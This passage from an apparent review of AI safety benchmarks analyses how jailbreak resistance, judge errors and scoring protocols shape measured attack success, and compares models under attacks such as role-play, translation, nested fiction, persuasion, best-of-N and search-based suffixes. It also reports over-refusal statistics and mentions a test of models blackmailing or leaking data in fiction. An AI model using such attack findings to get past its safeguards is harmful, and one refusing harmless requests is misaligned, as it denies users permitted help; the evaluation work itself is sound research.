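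*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on understanding. It tested Claude models on multiple-choice science questions with and without jailbreaks around them. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6 with the most reasoning lost 7.7%. A review of some transcripts linked the weaker models' losses to failures to work out the disguised question. The experiment measured accuracy, not how often the models refused, but the results imply that an attack that fairly tests refusal in one model can mostly test comprehension in another.

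Ren and colleagues tested models on hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, scoring ignorance as safety. These safety scores had correlations with capability of between −0.81 and −0.88. The multiple-choice questions involve neither plain refusal nor attacks, but they show that more capable models have more hazardous knowledge to give an attacker once they comply. Any judge that grades how useful a harmful answer is will therefore partly measure this difference in knowledge.

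*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, reports a threat score and a separate score for how well the model chooses what to refuse. The threat score is the share of risky requests that the model completes successfully, so a refusal and a failed attempt lower it equally. Someone worried about misuse of today's model might reasonably use the threat score. But forecasting misuse of later versions requires the second score, because protection that comes from incompetence will disappear when the developer makes the model more capable.

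### What a low correlation can and cannot show

The two effects of capability can cancel out if they are about equally strong. Suppose five models, evenly spaced in order of increasing capability, withhold harmful help 95%, 80%, 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. The weakest can't follow the attacks, the strongest recognizes them as attacks, and the middle one can follow them but often doesn't recognize them. The correlation between capability and safety is then zero, even though capability determines every score.

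A useless test would also show a low correlation with capability. If a judge tossed a coin for each response, the scores would have almost no correlation with capability or anything else. A ceiling has a similar effect. When the audit used a single role-play template, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so tied at the top score. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. It shows that the test doesn't simply rank models by capability, but not what the test does measure.

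If capable models really are better at seeing through attacks, an accurate test of resistance will correlate with capability, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the test is bad. Ren and colleagues worry about the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. That worry is justified for ANLI, which is itself a test of comprehension. For a jailbreak test, someone would need to check whether capable models score well because they recognise the harm or because of something irrelevant, such as a judge that gives higher scores to well-written refusals.

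### Agent tasks and jailbreaks

The audit provides some evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Its largest adjusted correlation is 0.72, between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, as one would expect if both tests measured a model's willingness to help with harm.

The audit compared models' resistance to three jailbreak templates with their results on 44 AgentHarm tasks, which take several steps and require tools. It doesn't report using any attack on the AgentHarm tasks, so those results are closer to a measure of plain refusal. To remove the influence of knowledge, the researchers ranked the models on both tests and on the capability measure, used the capability ranks to predict the other two, and correlated the prediction errors. The correlation was 0.50 with only the role-play template. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation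 to 0.72.

AgentHarm's adjusted correlations with other outcomes were much weaker, at 0.13 with a test of whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios and −0.23 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. The pattern fits a distinct tendency to refuse harmful help, but when the researchers resample by developer, the interval for the difference between 0.72 and 0.13 reaches down to zero.

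The most basic weakness of this result is that both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they agree partly by definition. The researchers call the agreement convergent evidence, not evidence of general safety. OpenAI models also grade both tests, which could add shared method variance, although another grader gave nearly the same jailbreak scores.

AgentHarm scores can also reflect incompetence. A model's safety score is 1 minus the average share of each harmful task that it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, of the 18 models that completed all three of the audit's main benchmarks. But it produced valid output for only 116 of 300 items on another agent test, so its high score may partly reflect incompetence. To check for this effect, the researchers replaced the completion score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini.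 The correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so failed attempts can't account for most of it.

Missing data are a more serious weakness, enough to make the finding doubtful. Two of the 21 models, Command R and Qwen 2.5 7B, had jailbreak and capability scores but no usable AgentHarm result. The researchers tried every combination of possible AgentHarm scores for the two, in steps of 0.01, and the correlation stayed positive, between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90, the interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90 and no longer exclude zero.

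### Over-refusal as a rival explanation

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that contains only attacks. It is resistant in a narrow sense, since no attacker will get harmful help from it, but its score is not evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Including harmless cases helps only if the scoring takes them into account. R-Judge includes safe records, but its main metric, F1, gives no direct credit for labelling them correctly. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models in the audit scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

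Several studies have compared how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gave 32 models openly harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. The harmless set was deliberately hard, containing only prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts nearly always refused more of the harmless ones too.

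*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation between violations and over-refusal across 72 models that received plain instructions for a robot. However, 44 of the models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which leaves little variation in over-refusal to correlate with violations. The trade-off between the two was strong within single developers' families, with a correlation of −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. Pooling all the families may have hidden this trade-off, because some developers' models are better than others' at both refusing harmful instructions and following harmless ones.

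The most useful evidence on attacks comes from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 500 prompts that use adversarial tactics to elicit help with weapons, political violence or crime, and paired each one with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For each attack, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains particular dangerous details, and three language models vote on every question. A model's risk score is the average percentage of questions with a majority of yes votes, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refuses. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Fortress* page gives both scores for 26 models.

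The table shows the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal, so a positive value means that safer models tend to refuse more harmless requests. The last three values are calculated from the researchers' published scores. For In and colleagues, safety is the average score under two attacks, and over-refusal is the rate measured without those attacks.

| Study | Models | Harmful prompts | Correlation |
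|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | Plain | 0.89 |
| *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* | 72 | Plain | 0.10 |
| Deniz and colleagues | 14 | Plain and reworded | 0.78 |
| Scale AI | 26 | Under attack | 0.78 |
| In and colleagues | 15 | Under attack | 0.65 |

The link with over-refusal therefore extends beyond plain requests, where it had already appeared in Desai and colleagues' work and in the refusal strictness factor. It also complicates comparisons in which better recognition of harm seems to explain a model's resistance. OpenAI's o-series models, which reason before they answer, had lower risk scores than its GPT models, and Knight and colleagues suggest that training them to reason about safety rules may be the cause. But o3 refused 7.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o. Similarly, the largest Llama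 3.1 model had a lower risk score than the 70-billion-parameter version (20.6 against 44.2) but a higher over-refusal rate (6.0% against 1.1%).

Experiments that change a model's behaviour also suggest a link between jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. When In and colleagues applied two simple attacks to 15 models, average refusal of dangerous requests fell from 21.3% to 13.5% under one and 8.9% under the other, while compliance with harmless requests rose from 79.8% to 83.1% and 91.5%. These attacks seem to suppress refusal in general, not just the model's ability to recognise danger. Defences can have the reverse effect. Cui and colleagues found that many defences work well against jailbreaks but make models refuse far more harmless prompts. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a defence that cut attack success by 40 percentage points in two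 models, but the study did not measure refusals of harmless prompts, so some or all of the gain could come from greater strictness.

### Does resistance survive a correction for strictness?

A common correction is Youden's J, which *CyberDualEval* calls refusal quality:

J = share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1

A model that refuses everything gets a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that answers everything. Only a model that makes every decision correctly gets 1. On plain biology requests, ranking models by J instead of refusal rate changes the order considerably. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J close to zero, so it hardly distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 although it refused only about half as often.

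Correcting for over-refusal changes the FORTRESS ranking much less. Risk there is a graded score, not a refusal rate, but 100 minus risk minus over-refusal is a reasonable equivalent of J. On this measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from first place to ninth, because it refused 21% of the harmless prompts. The other models hardly move, and the corrected and original rankings correlate at 0.97, mainly because over-refusal varied much less (0.5% to 21%) than risk (13 to 74).

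Models that rarely refuse harmless prompts can still differ widely in resistance. Eight of the 26 models refused fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts, but their risk scores ran from 24.8 for Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning to 74.4 for DeepSeek R1, with margins of error of about 3 points. Strictness can't explain a gap that large, and both models are highly capable. Similarly, Deniz and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o answered about the same share of harmless prompts (96.8% and 96.1%) but responded safely to 93.2% and 68.0% of the harmful ones.

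These gaps show that something besides strictness affects how models respond, though it could be peculiar to each test. To show that different tests share it, researchers would need to correlate two tests of resistance while holding over-refusal constant. If 1 and 2 are the tests and 3 is over-refusal, the partial correlation is

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

The closest available case is the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, although AgentHarm uses plain requests. In the audit, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.01 with over-refusal on XSTest. If the true value is zero, strictness can't have produced any of the 0.72. But only 17 models had both scores, and all but two of the models tested on XSTest refused 15% of its harmless questions or fewer, so the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. If it is 0.5, and jailbreak safety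 correlates with over-refusal at 0.78, as in FORTRESS, then the partial correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, controlling for over-refusal, is (0.72 − 0.39)/√(0.75 × 0.39), or about 0.61. Strictness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement between the two tests. The small number of models and the two missing scores are better reasons to doubt that agreement.

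## How much of a score comes from the judge and the prompts?

A correlation between two benchmarks can't show whether they disagree because of their prompts or their judges. To find out, testers have to grade the answers to one benchmark's prompts by another benchmark's rules. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did this with five benchmarks and found that changing the scoring protocol affected scores more than changing the prompts did. They added no attacks, and most of the prompts ask for harmful help openly, so the result concerns plain refusal. Other researchers have checked how accurately judges grade responses to attacks, where the errors can be even larger.

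### Five prompt sets and five scoring protocols

The five benchmarks all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI providers, but they differ greatly in which model judges whether an answer is unsafe and in the criteria it uses.

| Benchmark | Judge | What counts as unsafe | Average on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | The answer raises an ethical concern | 0.568 |
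| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | A score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of compliance | 2.5 out of 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | The answer contains specific harmful details | 0.201 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.211 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2 6B | The answer provides some kind of reply | 0.974 |

Each of the 13 open models answered every prompt once, and the researchers graded each answer under all five protocols, which makes 25 combinations of prompts and protocol. Because the answers are the same under every protocol, chance variation in what a model writes can't explain differences in scores between protocols.

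ForbiddenQuestions' own protocol classed nearly all of the answers to its prompts as unsafe. For the same answers, the rate was only about 45% under StrongREJECT's protocol, 35% under HarmEval's, 29% under HEx-PHI's and 12% under JailbreakBench's. A paper could report any of these figures as the models' rate of unsafe answers without making a mistake.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed the protocol but kept the prompts fixed, and when they changed the prompts but kept the protocol fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for changes of protocol and 0.099 for changes of prompts.

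The researchers call the evidence for that gap suggestive, which seems right. Protocols mattered more in only 8 of the 13 models, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each paired difference, gave p = 0.05. That test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a larger effect of protocols, and a two-sided test would give about 0.1. The gap was widest among the abliterated and fine-tuned models and narrower among the four ordinary chat models.

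The result doesn't depend on the ForbiddenQuestions protocol, which marks nearly everything as unsafe. The published standard deviations for four of the prompt sets range from 0.107 to 0.197, and they would be far larger if they included that protocol.

JailbreakBench's protocol gave the most consistent rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, followed by HEx-PHI's at 0.090. HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's were at about 0.14. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the consistency to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. Those may be part of the reason, but JailbreakBench's protocol also produces low rates, and a rate near zero has less room to vary.

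The StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts caused the least disagreement between protocols, and the HarmEval prompts caused the most. HarmEval selected its prompts with a classifier that detects toxic language, which favours offensive wording over requests with a definite harmful answer. The judges then have to score vague replies.

All these figures measure how much a model's score changes, not how much its rank changes. A uniformly strict protocol would shift scores without changing the ranking. The crossed study therefore supports the claim that unsafe rates depend on the protocol at least as much as on the prompts. It doesn't show which of the two reorders models more, because its ranking analysis combines protocol changes with prompt changes.

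### Stable ends and an unstable middle

The models at either end of the rankings, which leave out the ForbiddenQuestions protocol, moved little. The six most stable models had rank standard deviations of 0.78 or less, while the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations between 1.30 and 2.57.

The three least stable models had all been fine-tuned for a special field, two for finance and one for medicine. The finance model mentioned earlier ranged across nine of the 13 places in the ranking, and the other two each ranged across six. A buyer could take such a model for one of the better ones or reject it, depending on which combination they looked at.

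Fine-tuned models are also hard to test because two copies made in the same way can score differently on the same benchmark. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models on harmless general instructions, then tested them on the 440 plain harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%. Random word choices at test time contributed to the gap, but the training recipe, the prompts and the judge were the same throughout.

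Fraser and colleagues also noticed that a yes-or-no verdict can miss large differences in how harmful responses are. Two of their models received the label "fulfilled" for the same hate speech request, although one had written something essentially harmless and the other something highly toxic.

### Agreement by type of harm

A multitrait-multimethod matrix can show whether the benchmarks agree better on some kinds of harm than on others. For each of ten categories of harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the average rank correlation between different benchmarks' rankings of the models. They also calculated the average correlation between that category and the others within one benchmark. A category passes if the first average is higher than the second.

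| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
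| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

In the first seven rows, the two numbers are within 0.03 of each other. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, so these rows are ties, and "four of ten" makes the result sound more clear-cut than it is. In the last three rows, a model's rank depends much more on which benchmark the tester picked than on the type of harm.

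The near-ties are evidence against treating refusal of fraud as a separate trait. They fit better with plain refusal being a single property. In six categories the benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.78 or above, and models that refuse requests in one category mostly refuse them in the others, as they would if they had one general tendency to refuse. However, the three abliterated models help raise all of these correlations.

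The researchers matched categories by their labels, which may help explain the three clear failures, since "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may ask for different things. They also read the prompts on which the protocols disagreed most. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information, and a general explanation counts as harmful under one protocol but not under another that looks for usable steps. Others asked how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent. On race and politics, models often refused and then explained why, and a judge instructed to look broadly for ethical concerns could mark the explanation as unsafe. In these categories the protocols seem to define harm differently, so a more accurate judge would not make them agree.

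### How judge errors distort an attack success rate

Judges make mistakes even when everyone agrees on a definition of success, and those mistakes affect the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues derive the effect for the simple case of one response per goal. Let α be the true success rate, which a perfect judge would report. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes.

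Out of N responses, αN are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × αN of them. The other (1 − α)N are failures, of which it counts FPR × (1 − α)N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet the expected attack success rate (ASR), as scored by the judge, is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The judge's error rates on each system can be calculated from these figures.

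| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more real successes with system A and raises more false alarms with system B. Overall accuracy hides this difference because it counts both kinds of error alike. These errors can even reverse the systems' ranking. System A's expected ASR would not reach B's 0.60 until A's true success rate rose to 73%, so at a true rate of 70%, A would still look safer than B despite being much easier to jailbreak.

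A judge's errors distort a ranking less when its error rates are the same for every system. The expected gap between two systems' scores is then (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. With B's error rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12, and the order would stay the same. A tester who only wants a ranking can therefore use a fairly poor judge, provided that its error rates don't vary between systems.

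There are signs that judges are not equally accurate for every target model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and others that a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for compliance but rarely did so with other models. Mazeika and others found that measured success rates fall as the target's responses contain more tokens, possibly because judges make different errors on short and long texts. Few jailbreak studies report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model.

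The judge's false positives also matter more as models become more resistant. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones as successes. The expected measured success rate is then 1.8% + 9.8%, or 11.6%, and more than four in five of the reported successes are false. A ranking of very resistant models may mostly reflect how often the judge mistakes each model's refusals for successes.

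### Are judges reliable on responses to attacks?

Two studies from 2026 had very different results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges did little better than chance on responses to attacks. The researchers tested four open models on 100 requests from HarmBench, using four attacks and a fifth method, which was to repeat the plain request many times. Human labellers scored 6,642 of the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared four automated judges with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful.

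A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time on such a subset. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of responses to plain requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the threshold didn't help much. JailJudge, a judge built specifically for jailbreaks, scored a random harmful response from the Llama model above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

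*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two other sets of human-labelled responses to attacks. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each one, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT's rubric reached 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. Mu used the same language model for the five methods that need a general one, so the differences among those five come from their instructions and procedure.

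Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from how they chose the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* first ran a StrongREJECT judge over all the responses and sent human labellers only the ones it flagged as harmful. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, so this avoided paying people to label thousands of refusals. But the filter also removed the easy cases and kept the responses that the judge had wrongly flagged.

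A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which responses it is tested on. Suppose a test set has 850 obvious refusals, 100 harmful answers and 50 harmless answers that look harmful. If a judge correctly classifies all the refusals, 90 of the harmful answers and 10 of the lookalikes, its accuracy is 95%. On a set with only 50 harmful answers and the 50 lookalikes, the same judge would get about 45 and 10 right, for an accuracy of about 55%.

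HarmBench's classifier is the only judge that both studies tested. Its accuracy was 88.3% on Mu's first set, JailbreakQR, which includes refusals, compared with 45% and 58% in the other study. Because the classifier was the same, most of the gap must come from the material it judged.

Refusals can't be the full explanation, however. Mu's second set, JailMeter-Eva, contains none, and the better methods still did well on it. All of its 330 responses come from GPT-4o mini, under eight attacks, and nobody had selected them for fooling a judge. The other study included a method called best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with random changes to the spelling. That many attempts will produce some odd response that a judge misreads. The human labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A judge that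 looks for usable detail would disagree with the labellers about those responses even if it read them correctly.

The two sets of figures cover different kinds of responses, so neither is the single true accuracy of judges. Mu's results on JailbreakQR are closer to what a tester would see over a mixture of refusals and answers. The other study helps show how far to trust a reported success, since every reported success is a response that a judge has flagged. Its published breakdown of flagged responses is inconsistent, because it counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps the percentages. The number of responses falls as the harm score rises, so the harmless ones were probably the majority.

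Mu's data also call for caution, because JailbreakQR comes from the same team as JADES, and JailMeter-Eva from the same team as JailMeter, another of the tested methods. Each dataset may therefore use the same definition of success as its team's method. JADES ranked first on both datasets, which is somewhat reassuring.

High accuracy can also overstate how good a judge is when successes are rare. Only 73 of the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time. Its other published rates imply that it reported 85 successes, of which the human labels support 55, and missed 18. Its ASR would be 26%, against a true figure of 22%. The two rates are close because the false successes and the missed ones partly cancel, which might not happen with a different target model.

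*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy depended on the combination of target model and attack, which is worrying for ranking models. Responses to plain requests were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama 3.1 8B and considerably easier when they came from the larger Gemma. Under the formula, such differences in accuracy would make comparisons between models unfair. Mu's main results pool the four target models in JailbreakQR, and JailMeter-Eva has only one, so these results can't show whether the better methods are equally accurate for all models.

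Using several judges instead of one does not reliably prevent scoring errors. On some requests in the study, the four judges gave almost unanimous verdicts that usually differed from the human labels.

### Correcting a score for judge errors

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can reverse the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. But testers need separate error rates for each system, and to estimate them, people must label both responses that the judge marked as safe and responses that it flagged.

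*A Coin Flip for Safety* had labels only for flagged responses. It multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In the case it highlights, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N was apparently better at producing responses that the judge wrongly flagged than at getting harmful help.

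This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge misses. Precision equals TPR × α divided by the ASR, so multiplying precision by the ASR gives TPR × α. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the result is 0.38 for system A and 0.45 for system B, so A still looks safer even though the true success rates are equal.

### One attack class and three verdicts

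The type of attack can affect a judge's errors as much as the target model does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and scored the responses with three judges. Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model used StrongREJECT's written instructions to judge whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

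One of the eight attacks translates the request into a language for which models have little training data. Across the three models, its success rate was 96.0% (144 of 150 goals) when scored by keyword matching, 62.7% (94) by the classifier and 2.7% (4) by the rubric judge. It ranked first among the attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge.

The replies explain most of this. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 just translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task. Those replies contain no refusal phrase, but they give no harmful help either. Someone relying on keyword matching would conclude that these models are almost defenceless against translation, when the attack had mostly failed to convey the request.

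The gap between two judges can vary with the attack, so a tester can't correct for it by treating one judge as uniformly stricter. The classifier found no successes for an attack that sets the request inside nested fictional scenes, while the rubric judge gave it a success rate of 37.3%. For attacks that use persuasion, the success rates were 6.7% and 52.7%. Part of the disagreement arises because several attacks produced more than one candidate response per goal, and the three procedures chose among the candidates differently. Nobody has checked this version of the rubric judge against human labels on these responses.

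For the question of whether resistance is one property, the order of the models matters more than the order of the attacks. Averaging the published rates over the eight attacks gives these ASRs, each the share of goals judged successful:

| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

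The models keep the same order under all three, even though the rates differ by a factor of up to 4.5 and the order of the attacks changes. This modestly supports a stable ranking. But there are only three models, and Vicuna is by far the weakest, so this could be another case where the rankings agree only because one model is extreme. The order of the models did change within single attack classes. Under the nested-fiction attack, for instance, keyword matching put Vicuna slightly above Qwen3 (78% against 72%), while the rubric judge put Qwen3 well above Vicuna (50% against 32%).

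The gaps between models change with the judge as much as the rates do. Llama 2 and Qwen3 are 29 points apart by keyword matching and 3 points apart by the classifier. A developer would therefore conclude that Llama 2's safety training had made a large difference if they used keyword matching, but not if they used the classifier.

### The format of the question

A benchmark maker also chooses whether the model picks from a list of options or writes its own answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how this choice affects scores for social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed). A separate part of the study covers plain refusal and over-refusal. Gringras did not test jailbreaks, so the results don't measure resistance to attack.

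In the format comparison, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in free text. The percentages are shares of safe answers, except for the two knowledge tests at the bottom, where they are shares of correct answers. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
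| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple choice and free text changed scores on the safety tests by roughly 5 to 20 points. A language model judged the free-text answers, while a program read the chosen option in the multiple-choice ones. The gap therefore combines the effects of format and judge, and can't be evidence that models behave more safely when they write freely. The change in score also varied between models. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 came first in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus came first in free text, with 75.0% against 60.0%. Two other models also swapped places, and the rank correlation between the two formats was 0.8 across the five models.

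The part of the study closest to this subject uses 125 harmful prompts and 375 harmless ones from XSTest and OR-Bench, all plain. Gringras first scored the responses by searching for refusal phrases, then rescored them with a language model. The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In one of them, DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to fall 14 points under keyword scoring but rose almost 4 when the language model did the scoring.

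Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with each other far more often on a sample of these answers (kappa 0.86). A third, GPT-5.2, agreed less well with the study's verdicts (kappa 0.49), on a sample of only 50.

Gringras also divided the variance in 60,112 individual verdicts from six models. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times or split a task into parts. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold for 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation between individual verdicts.

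The 15.1% means only that some benchmarks are harder than others on average, which does not change the order of the models. It is not the share of a model's score that is an artefact. For rankings, the figures to compare are the 1.5% that comes from stable differences between models and the 1.9% that comes from models doing relatively better on one benchmark than on another. The second is slightly larger, so the order depends considerably on the benchmark.

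Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 from the five models with complete data, treating both the benchmarks and the scaffolds as samples from larger sets. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and it was 0.00 before Gringras removed some faulty records. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence of near-zero generalizability across benchmarks, but the October 2026 version does not establish that, because five models are too few to distinguish a useless composite score from a very good one.

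Even a precise value would be weak evidence about jailbreak resistance. The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusal and over-refusal, and there is no reason to expect a model's rank on one to predict its rank on the others. If these are separate constructs, their combined score should have a low G, even if a score made only from jailbreak tests had a high one.

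## Does a model that resists one attack resist the others?

If jailbreak resistance is a single property, a model that resists role-play better than other models should also resist ciphers, persuasion and long conversations better. Published comparisons of models across attacks partly support this. A few models are hard to jailbreak by almost any method, but the ranking of the others often changes from one attack to the next. The results in this section come from models under attack, except where a study used plain requests as a baseline.

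### Nineteen attacks on six models

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks on six models while looking for good combinations of defences. They used the same 100 harmful goals and the same judge for every test, so differences in goals or judge can't explain why two attacks rank the models differently. The table shows their results for plain requests and for three attacks that add text found by automated search. Each figure is the share of goals for which at least one version of the attack worked in a single run, averaged over repeated runs. A run of Adaptive uses one version, while a run of DSN or GCG uses five, so the DSN and GCG figures are not single-attempt rates.

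| Model | Plain request | Adaptive | DSN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.4% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.9% | 0.1% | 85.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 84.9% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2% | 11.9% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

These rates give a rank correlation of 0.31 between Adaptive and DSN, 0.71 between Adaptive and GCG, and 0.83 between DSN and GCG. Six models are far too few to show that DSN and GCG test the same weakness and Adaptive a different one. The usual approximation gives an interval of −0.67 to 0.90 for the lowest correlation and 0.05 to 0.98 for the highest.

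Most of the disagreement between Adaptive and DSN comes from one model, Llama 2. Without it, their correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.80. Its results are odd because Luo and Han generated three of the five DSN strings on Llama 2 and the other two on Vicuna, so Llama 2 faced an attack built for it while most of the other models faced one built for a different model. They also generated two of the five GCG strings on Llama 2, which may partly explain why DSN and GCG agree. The low correlation between Adaptive and DSN therefore reflects where the attack strings were generated more than differences between kinds of resistance.

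Across the 171 pairs of the 19 attacks, the rank correlation averages 0.66. It ranges from −0.20, between an attack that hides the request in a longer sequence and one that assigns the model a persona, to a perfect 1, between a search-based attack and an instruction that restricts how the model may answer. Those last two attacks have little in common, so attacks don't need similar methods to rank the models similarly. But Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for much of the average, because it had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, under 17 of the 19 attacks. Among the other five models, the average falls to 0.49.

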